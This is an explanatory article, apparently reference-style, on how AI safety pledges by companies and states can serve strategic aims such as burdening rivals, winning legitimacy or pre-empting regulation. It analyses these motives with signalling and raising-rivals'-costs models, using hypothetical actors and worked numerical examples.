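# AI safety commitments as strategic instruments against rivals

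## What a strategic safety commitment is and why motive is hard to read

A safety commitment is a public promise by a state or a company to limit, test or disclose something for the sake of safety. Examples include a car maker's promise to recall every vehicle with a faulty airbag and a government's promise to stop testing a class of missile. In artificial intelligence, most such promises concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses almost the same definition, general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

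A commitment is strategic when the party making it expects to gain from how others respond, for example if a competitor has to spend more or a legislature delays a law. A strategic commitment can still be sincere, since a company can believe everything in its pledge and also know that the pledge will hurt a competitor more than itself. Critics often argue that such a gain is the real reason for a promise, and in the autumn of 2026 several parties to the debate over slowing frontier AI accused one another of having this motive. The accusation is hard to judge from outside because observers can see the promise and some of its consequences but not the organisation's reasons, which may differ from one office to the next.

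### The forms a commitment takes

The simplest form is a unilateral pledge, which one party makes for itself alone. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), describes Google's 2018 pledge, made after staff protests, to stop developing AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped it in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

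In a joint pledge, several parties sign one text. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, and the total eventually reached 15, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Governments and companies can also sign together, as they did in November 2026 with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration from the French president's office.

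A conditional commitment binds its maker only if others make or keep the same promise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they have catastrophic risk under control, it promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own development until it does. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it promises to delay development for as long as it needs to make the same strong argument, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

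A state proposes an international norm when it asks all states to accept a rule of conduct that no treaty yet imposes, such as never letting software alone decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A company or a state can also ask for binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble nuclear materials. According to *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, his remedy was to greatly expand the government's role in regulating AI. Such a request is not strictly a promise, but it belongs here because the party asking normally offers to live under the rule too.

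A unilateral pledge at first burdens only the party that makes it, while a binding rule burdens everyone under the law, including competitors who never agreed to it. People are therefore quickest to suspect a party of trying to burden a rival when it requests rules or proposes norms. Readers can also mistake one form of commitment for another. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on that rewrite, Karnofsky noted that earlier versions had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Many readers had nonetheless thought that the company had bound itself to keep those commitments regardless.

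### Four motives

Suppose a hypothetical company, Halden, promises not to release any model until an outside laboratory has checked whether it helps people make biological weapons, and urges every other developer to do the same. Suppose also that a hypothetical state, Norvia, offers to cap the computing power used in any one training run on its soil and invites all other states to adopt the cap. The table gives four reasons each might have for its commitment, which would be worded the same way whatever the reason.

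| Motive | Halden | Norvia |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a danger | Its last model gave testers usable advice on growing a pathogen. | Its scientists expect that a much larger model could slip out of its developers' control, whichever country builds it. |
| Burdening a rival | It has a standing contract with the only qualified laboratory. A smaller competitor would wait months for a slot. | It has already trained its largest models, and a rival state is about to start. |
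| Winning legitimacy | Hospitals and ministries hesitate to buy from so young a company. | It came late to AI and wants a seat where other states write the technical standards. |
| Averting regulation | A licensing bill is close to passing, and the pledge gives undecided legislators a reason to wait. | Its neighbours are drafting a treaty with inspectors. A voluntary cap without inspectors might satisfy enough of them to stop it. |

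Raising rivals' costs is economists' term for gaining an advantage by making competitors' operations more expensive. Halden gains this way only if its competitors also have to run the test, because a law requires it or customers come to expect it. Legitimacy is others' acceptance that an actor is entitled to its position or influence. Pre-emption is adopting a voluntary measure to avert or weaken a binding rule.

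Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts attributed similar reasons to the industry: "to look good", to keep the regulatory burden low, and to maximise profit. One expert named regulatory certainty, which fits none of the rows above very well, since a company may want a stable rule simply so that it can plan. These are outsiders' interpretations, because the team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models.

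### Why the wording gives so little away

An opportunist has good reason to copy the language of a sincere party, because a pledge that sounds self-serving won't win legitimacy or prevent legislation. Halden's worried engineers and its most cynical lobbyist would therefore probably draft the same sentence. The 15 companies that signed on to the White House commitments all accepted the same eight, so nobody could sort them by motive from the text alone.

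Loose wording makes motive harder to read. The signatories of the Paris Call committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks". A company could sign that because it wants strict tests or because it hopes the framework will ratify what it already does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

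Theorists call a statement cheap talk when making or breaking it has no consequences for the speaker. The opposite is a costly signal, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines as a statement or action whose sender faces a political, reputational or monetary penalty for failing to follow through. A stricter definition, more useful for judging sincerity, is an act or promise whose consequences would deter an insincere party from copying it. If Halden's pledge costs a million dollars and every AI company can spare that much, paying it doesn't distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. Formal models of signalling can be used to calculate how high the cost must be to do so.

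Even if a rival reads a motive correctly, the motive may later change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define a commitment as a pledge to take, or not to take, some future action, and call it credible if adversaries believe that the maker will uphold it. Credibility in this sense depends on what adversaries believe, and they may misjudge whether a government is honest. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it gained the advantage. They add that intentions change as officials leave office or change their minds, and that an adversary may expect dominance itself to make a government more aggressive.

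A company's later conduct is limited evidence of why it made a commitment. Google's reversal on weapons could mean that it never meant its pledge, or that it meant it in 2018 but thought it unwise by 2025. A promise that a company has kept so far is also ambiguous, because keeping it may not yet have required the company to give anything up.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Most real commitments probably have several motives behind them. The best-known account of how that happens comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew plenty. He also found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid the economists would succeed in getting the rules removed.

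Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. The two groups could support the same laws without liking each other or even speaking.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but would never support a ban on drinking it, which Baptists might. His leading example from the 1970s was the 1977 US Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. This made low-sulphur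 coal from the western states much less attractive. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated the requirement.

Yandle extended the idea to states. After the 1997 Kyoto protocol on climate change, the European Union resisted letting the United States meet its target cheaply by buying emission credits abroad, and Yandle interpreted this as an attempt to raise a rival's costs. The Europeans also had an environmental argument, because Russia's emissions had already collapsed along with Soviet industry and some of the credits for sale would not have represented any new reduction. An observer who knew only the European position could not have told which motive was behind it.

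One organisation can also have both motives. In 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, a group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol. Friends of the Earth claimed that public pressure had worked. Yandle quoted a Shell chairman on the company's plans to promote gas in countries with large coal reserves, where climate policy would help gas displace coal. Both explanations could be true.

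It is easier to use the theory to identify who gains from a rule than to establish their motives. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of US federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the quarterly earnings of the timber company Weyerhaeuser rose by 81 per cent. Weyerhaeuser would have benefited from those prices whether or not it had done anything to protect the owl. Yandle cites a report that the company paid biologists to look for owl habitat on land other than its own, which hints at a strategic motive. But the company could reply that it had restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the rules.

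The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that companies in such alliances may share their concerns. It argues that strict rules would still favour the large developers, because compliance costs are hardest on small firms and newcomers.

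### Three questions that public argument runs together

Whether the pledger is sincere, whether the pledge gives it an advantage and whether the pledge reduces risk are separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner piece was "Dario Amodei's doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". The word "conveniently" uses the advantage to cast doubt on Amodei's sincerity, without further evidence. In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation on the social media platform X. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, objected that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That may well be right, but it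 concerns how rules affect an industry, not what Amodei believes or whether the rules would make anyone safer.

A self-interested pledge can reduce risk. If Halden wants outside testing only because a competitor will have to queue for it, the tests may still catch a dangerous model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a related result with a mathematical model in which a regulator sets minimum safety standards, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and specialists adapt it for particular uses. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can improve safety and performance, and leave all of them better off than they would be without regulation. A developer could therefore lobby for such standards purely out of self-interest, and they would still make the public safer.

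Sincere motives do not guarantee a good outcome. In the same model, a weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire even if its supporters mean well. The model shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how common they are. Anthropic argues that a developer who paused alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. If so, a sincere pause could fail, though the argument also suits a company that would rather not pause.

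The R Street Institute says its conclusion holds "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That is defensible as a claim about who gains from strict rules. But whether the public loses depends heavily on how large the risks are, since a rule that entrenches three companies could still leave the public better off if it prevents a catastrophe.

The term "regulatory capture" causes a similar problem. It means shaping regulation to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. Wei and colleagues apply it only when a policy outcome is against the public interest and industry influence produced that outcome. Neither condition concerns motive, so a sincere company can capture a regulator, and obtaining a rule in the public interest doesn't count as capture even if the company acted out of greed.

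People who allege capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem self-serving, and *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that firms can allege capture to fend off regulation. The post recommends looking up what people said before they had a profit motive. This is a reasonable check only on sincerity, because a founder who feared AI long before owning shares in an AI company may still be asking for a rule whose only effect is to slow competitors down.

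## Signalling models of when a pledge is informative

Economists and political scientists study hidden motives with two-player models. A sender knows something about itself, such as whether it means its pledge, and a receiver must decide how to treat the sender without knowing this. Theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither player could do better by acting differently and the receiver draws correct inferences from what it sees. A pledge is informative if, in equilibrium, sincere senders make it more often than insincere ones.

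### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The sender learns a fact that lies somewhere on a scale and can send any message without penalty. The receiver, who cannot check the message, then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests overlap, but the sender always prefers a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose.

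Suppose Halden, the hypothetical AI company, knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator decides how freely Halden may sell the model, on the same scale. The regulator wants the level of freedom to equal the level of safety, while Halden always wants 0.1 more freedom than that. If the regulator believed any exact figure Halden reported, Halden would overstate the model's safety, so exact figures can't be credible.

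Halden can, however, credibly report whether the safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator answers "below" with 0.15 and "above" with 0.65, the average safety in each range. When the true figure is exactly 0.3, Halden would like the regulator to answer 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Halden prefers the low answer when the figure is lower and the high answer when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. These numbers follow from a version of the model that Wolitzky (2024) solves for MIT students in *Cheap Talk*. If Halden's bias is b, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, so nothing Halden says is informative once b reaches 0.25.

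A safety pledge is usually a harder case, because sincere and opportunistic developers both want people to trust them. Wolitzky notes that talk conveys nothing when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is and the receiver can only grant or refuse that response. Talk can still help when there are two things to compare. A seller with two goods can credibly tell a buyer which is better, since it earns the same from either, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, people who would never believe a developer's claim that two dangers are both small might still believe it about which is worse.

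Diplomats also seem to learn more from cheap talk than the theory predicts. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager describes a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia privately and in noncommittal language. German leaders had not publicly staked their reputation on it, and the message had no explicit cost, so most theories imply that Russia should have learned nothing from it.

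### A cost that only the sincere will pay

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how a cost can make a message believable. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Spence assumed that education is more costly for less productive people and does not make anyone more productive. If the difference in cost is large enough, only productive people will find a degree worth getting, so employers can infer productivity from it.

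A safety pledge can work in the same way. Suppose customers think there is a 30% chance that Halden is sincere about outside testing, and that being believed is worth $10 million to Halden. The pledge would cost a sincere Halden $4 million, because it would have run most of the tests anyway. It would cost an opportunistic Halden $12 million, because it would have to hold back products it had planned to rush out. A sincere Halden would gain $6 million by pledging and an opportunistic one would lose $2 million, so only a sincere Halden pledges. Customers who see the pledge can then be certain that Halden is sincere. Theorists call this a separating equilibrium, and it exists because the reward lies between the two costs.

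If the pledge is free, sincere and opportunistic companies both make it, an outcome called a pooling equilibrium. Out of 100 companies like Halden, the 30 sincere ones and the 70 opportunists all pledge, so customers still believe that any one of them has a 30% chance of being sincere.

Suppose the pledge also hurts a rival, for instance because customers begin to demand the same tests from the rival, and that this harm is worth 5 to the opportunist. The pledge's net cost to the opportunist falls from 12 to 7, which is less than 10, so the opportunist pledges too. Customers who understand this go back to 30%, and the pledge is no longer informative. Any benefit above 2 would have had the same effect. For the pledge to be informative again, it would have to cost the opportunist more than 15 before counting the harm to the rival, while still costing a sincere company less than 10. A pledge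 can therefore stop being informative without any change in its wording, because its maker now has a competitor that the pledge would hurt.

This calculation assumes that Halden receives the full 10 whenever it pledges, perhaps because a ministry buys only from companies that have pledged. If the reward instead depends on how confident customers are, the signal may weaken without disappearing. Suppose that 70% confidence is worth 7. With the 5 from hurting the rival, an opportunist's total benefit equals its cost of 12, so it is indifferent between pledging and staying silent. In equilibrium, about 18% of opportunists pledge, just enough to lower customers' confidence to 70%. On these assumptions, an observer who learns that a pledge hurts a rival should give it less weight but not ignore it.

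Even a signal that works may be wasteful. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, points out that the information may be worth less to society than the resources used to convey it. Safety tests are less open to this objection than the degree in Spence's model, which is useful only as a signal, because they may catch a dangerous AI model as well as reveal something about the company that runs them.

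### Hidden costs, extra audiences and companies that cannot pay

In the example, customers know what the pledge would cost each kind of company, but in practice outsiders rarely do. Suppose customers know only that half of all opportunists have a rival to hurt. Those 35 opportunists pledge along with the 30 sincere companies, so a company that pledges has a 46% chance of being sincere. The pledge is still informative, but much less than if customers could tell which companies had such a rival.

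Observers also need to know what the sender would have done anyway. Patell and Guest argue that government spending on research to make AI systems follow written rules is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because developers and governments want such systems regardless. CSET adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries, so an official could easily misjudge how burdensome a company's promise is.

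An extra audience can make a signal uninformative, just as a rival can. If legislators also reward Halden's pledge with another 5, the total reward is 15, and the opportunist will give up 12 to get it. Audiences can also interpret the same act differently. CSET gives the example of American support for "democratic AI", which builds commitments to human rights and privacy into the technology. This support shows some partners what the United States values, but it could alienate others and invite charges of hypocrisy. Patell and Guest suggest that tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes might reassure an adversary, but warn that it could also signal that new AI-derived weapons are coming.

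Some sincere companies may be unable to afford the signal. If half of the sincere companies in the example cannot raise the 4 million, 15 sincere companies and 70 opportunists stay silent. A silent company then has an 18% chance of being sincere, down from 30% before anyone pledged. Silence is therefore weak evidence against a company, and observers who rely on it will misjudge the sincere companies that could not afford to pledge.

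*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) changes Spence's model so that some employers are better than others at judging applicants directly. Some of the most able applicants then skip the education that would signal their ability, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. Similarly, an AI company whose main customers can inspect its models themselves might see little point in a public pledge.

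### Threats and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied costly signalling to international crises. A leader knows how willing the country is to fight but the opponent does not, so the leader has a reason to bluff. Fearon compared two ways of making a threat believable. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish any retreat. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

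A pure sunk cost can only convey information, because it does not change whether the leader would rather fight or back down. Tying hands conveys information and also changes what the leader will later want to do. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, therefore describes sinking costs as signalling and tying hands as commitment. The difference matters for safety pledges because a penalty for breaking a pledge can make even an insincere company keep it.

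In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so makes war more likely. Fearon recognised that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model did not explain. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation works as both kinds of signal at once, because a state has to pay for it whatever happens and it also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Few real signals are purely of one kind, so Fearon's result that nobody bluffs is a poor guide to any particular pledge.

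### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four types, two of which political scientists had not studied separately. The table gives an AI example of each type, based on suggestions by CSET.

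| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid at the outset** | Sunk cost: a government builds a centre for testing AI models. | Reducible cost: a company invests in models whose inner workings people can interpret. |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: a state agrees to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. | Tying hands: a company publicly promises to test its models, and would lose customers if it broke the promise. |

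Quek compares reducible costs, the least familiar kind, to packing a suitcase before threatening to move out after a quarrel. Packing takes effort, but it saves effort later only if the person leaves. If a company promises to examine its models' reasoning for signs of danger, early spending on interpretable models makes those examinations cheaper, but the company gets no such saving if it abandons the promise. The signal is weaker if interpretable models also sell better, because a company that never meant to keep the promise could then recover the money from sales.

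The weakness of installment costs is that the sender can sometimes stop paying them. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Some installments are inescapable, for instance because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. But a company that promises to fund an outside auditor every year can cancel next year's payment, so its promise is credible only to the extent that a contract or public anger would enforce it.

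Historical evidence for any one mechanism is hard to isolate. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Quek suggests that other costs may have made some threats believable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo naval base, which would have reduced deaths in a war. Shortly before he proposed a settlement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. But he learned at about the same time that American forces were on high alert and that an attack on Cuba might be close, so nobody can say how much the hospital preparations mattered.

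CSET uses the four mechanisms to study military AI, democratic AI and companies' release of large language models. It classes votes in international bodies as tying hands and licensing requirements for AI algorithms as a sunk cost. Licensing fits awkwardly in that category because it costs the companies that need licences much more than the government that imposes it, so a rival state may learn little from it about the government's intentions. CSET's general definition of a costly signal, which requires a penalty for backing down, also fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, since the sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it keeps its word.

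### Reassurance between distrustful states

A state that offers to limit its weapons or its AI wants to look peaceful, unlike the leaders Fearon models, who want to look willing to fight. It also risks having a hostile rival exploit its restraint. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when two such states can still come to trust each other.

In the model, each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In each of two rounds, both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs.

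| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than cheat it, and a hostile state would rather cheat. Both types lose the same amount when cheated. In a single round, a benign state will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign. If two benign states each put that chance at 30%, they will defect against each other even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

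An earlier round with suitable stakes can prevent this. With these payoffs and 30% trust, benign states cooperate and hostile ones defect in the first round if its stakes are between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second. Below that range, a hostile state has reason to cooperate at first so that it can gain more by cheating later, and above it, a benign state won't risk cooperating. At 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. Two states that barely trust each other might therefore begin by exchanging reports of AI accidents and consider limits on their largest training runs only later.

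Offensive realists, who argue that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that such a middle range exists in practice. They expect signals to be either too dangerous for a benign state to send or so safe that a hostile state would send them too. Kydd replies that both types fear being cheated, but only the hostile type gives up something it wants by not cheating, so some workable range exists at any level of trust above zero. His reply is sound within the model, but governments that can only guess at each other's payoffs could easily miss a range as narrow as 0.2 to 0.25. In a laboratory test, Yoder and Haynes found that intermediate stakes worked best but produced less cooperation than the model predicted.

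Kydd's result also requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A proposal that burdens a rival can violate this condition. Norvia, the hypothetical state that offers to cap training runs after finishing its own largest models, gives up little by cooperating even if it is hostile, so its rival should learn almost nothing from the offer.

### Showing restraint with powerful AI

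Patell and Guest apply these theories to a possible future in which the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Adversaries might fear that this AI would let the United States dominate them permanently, and might attack first. Patell and Guest stress that such dominance may be impossible, but the fear of it could still be dangerous.

In their model, the United States sends a signal and an adversary decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, the United States gains the power to dominate and decides whether to use it. Suppose that war would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and that domination is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained United States would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. Any sunk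 or installment cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type, so neither kind of cost can separate them. This is the reverse of Halden's case, because here the insincere party gains more from being believed.

Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 50. Both an aggressive and a restrained United States would then make the promise and keep it, so the adversary would learn nothing about American intentions but could still rely on the promise. A penalty that large is hard to find, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what others thought of it. A reducible cost, such as a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word, would not rely on reputation, but it would have to be just as large.

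Reassurance is even harder when intentions might change. Suppose the adversary would lose 100 from being dominated and 10 from war. Even after an otherwise convincing signal, it should refrain from war only if it thinks a restrained United States has at most a 10% chance of turning aggressive.

Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could start soon. Regular diplomacy could update reassurances and provide a channel for negotiating stronger ones, but private assurances are cheap talk. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. But training does not reliably make systems obey these documents, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo that training. Controls built into hardware could restrict dangerous capabilities, but these might take several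 years to develop, and AI that only helped with general research could still lead to new weapons.

Other measures concern American institutions. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, though they might behave differently once they had overwhelming power. Congress could demand a greater say over first strikes and covert action. The wording of such a law would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week, and an automated strike might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest think any single measure would probably be inadequate but several together might be enough.

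Their more speculative options would put something valuable at risk or make an attack physically difficult. The United States could keep AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after an act of aggression. But powerful AI might create so much wealth that the loss seemed trivial, or help the United States take the chips back by force. Weapons could have built-in limits that stopped them from firing before an enemy attacked. These weapons would have to make up much of the American arsenal, and neither side could be capable of fooling the limits. A third option would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike, somewhat like the provision for restoring United Nations sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States might build new systems that the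 mechanism did not cover.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if adversaries were sure that the United States would gain the power to dominate them and would want to use it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries doubt one or both of these things and modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. This view is plausible but rests on informal argument, because the formal models all assume that the United States gains the power to dominate.

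### Making claims easier to check

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of November 2024, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies and militaries will cut corners on safety if they cannot tell whether their competitors are doing the same. He looks for evidence of benignness that outsiders can check. A system or organisation is benign, in his sense, if it poses no significant danger to third parties and its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate.

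Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme, where a sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure at the other, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Inspections and audits would move AI pledges towards verifiable disclosure. Such checks are difficult because the evidence may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses, and because one AI system can have both harmless and harmful uses.

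Brundage wants researchers to work out what information outsiders need, and governments to track computing power so that nobody can hide a large project. Neutral auditors could confirm some claims without publishing the evidence behind them. Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, such as a secret data centre or a company that shows auditors a different model from the one it uses. A well-designed reward would put liars at much greater risk than honest developers, which would create the difference in costs that Spence's model requires. The scheme would also need safeguards against fabricated accusations and leaks of dangerous technology.

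Trials could show whether such verification methods work. Brundage models these trials on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Nuclear and chemical inspections give some reason for optimism, though Brundage concedes that a decisive demonstration might require a government to give up more flexibility than it would accept.

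## Competition models of how a safety rule can profit the firm that accepts it

In the signalling example, Halden's $5 million gain from hurting a rival was an assumption. Economists can explain such a gain with models of competition. When a rule raises a rival's costs, the rival produces less, and the firm that accepted the rule can sell more at a higher price. Sometimes the firm's gain exceeds its compliance costs.

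### Regulation as something industries seek

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something industries try to obtain, because governments have a power to coerce that companies lack. This challenged the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry might seek a subsidy, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer control over entry to cash, since a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it.

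One of Stigler's examples was trucking. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. The link with road surfaces suggests that legislators also cared about damage to the roads, so both public and private interests helped to predict the limits.

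Stigler concluded that industries, "as a rule", acquire regulation and benefit most from it. Fifty years later, an essay in the online magazine ProMarket called this an overstatement. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that even rules that make people safer on balance, such as the requirement to prove that a new drug works, can favour large firms.

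### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained why industries want regulation, but a rule can also help one firm at the expense of others in the same industry. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals survive, and the cost increase may be hard to reverse. Salop and Scheffman gave the example of a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

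In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small firms decide how much to sell at that price. The dominant firm is sure to gain if, with its output unchanged, the rule would raise the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. How far the price rises depends on how buyers and small firms respond. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and buyers and small firms are equally sensitive to price. By Salop and Scheffman's formula, the rule must then raise the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by more than three times as much as it raises the dominant firm's average cost. If buyers would purchase the same amount at any price, the rule only has to raise the small firms' marginal cost by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost.

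The small firms usually lose, though the higher price makes up for some of their extra cost. Consumers usually lose too, unless the rule also makes the product more attractive. A safety standard might do this, for example if hospitals would pay more for an AI system that an independent laboratory had tested.

### A worked example with two firms

Economists often use the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs the leader 20 and the rival 30. A firm with unit cost c does best by producing (100 − c − q)/2, where q is the other firm's output. If the other firm's unit cost is d, solving this condition for both firms gives an output of (100 − 2c + d)/3. The firm's profit is the square of its output, because its profit on each unit equals the number of units it sells.

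| Rule or pledge | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 900 | 400 |
| A rule adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and 12 to the rival's | 55 | 1,024 | 169 |
| A rule adds 12 to both | 58 | 676 | 256 |
| A rule adds 12 to the leader's and 3 to the rival's | 55 | 529 | 484 |
| The leader alone adopts a measure that adds 3 | 51 | 784 | 441 |

In this formula, the leader's output falls by two thirds of any increase in its own unit cost and rises by one third of any increase in the rival's. The leader therefore gains only if the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. The condition is easier to meet with more rivals. With four rivals, the leader would gain if each rival's unit cost rose by more than 1.25 times as much as its own, provided that they all stayed in the market.

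Under the rule that adds 3 and 12, the leader gains 124, the rival loses 231 and buyers lose 237.5. The net loss is 344.5, so the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that.

The leader loses 116 if it adopts the measure alone, and the rival gains 41. A leader interested only in profit might still pledge to adopt it, betting that this would lead to a rule. If a rule otherwise had no chance, the bet would be profitable on average once the pledge raised that chance to just over 48%. A conditional commitment is much safer. If the leader promises to adopt the measure once the rival does, it loses nothing while it waits and gains 124 if the rival adopts it. A sincere leader that feared losing sales to a less careful company might choose the same wording.

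The example treats compliance as a cost per unit, as most of this literature does. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional models concern variable costs. But testing an AI model before release is closer to a fixed cost, because the developer runs the tests once however many people use the model. In the two-firm example, a fixed cost of up to 400 would leave prices and output unchanged, while a higher one would drive the rival out of the market. The leader would then earn 1,600 minus the fixed cost, which is more than its original 900 if the cost is below 700. The leader would therefore gain from a fixed cost between 400 and 700 and lose from a smaller or larger one.

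### When the leader bears the heavier burden

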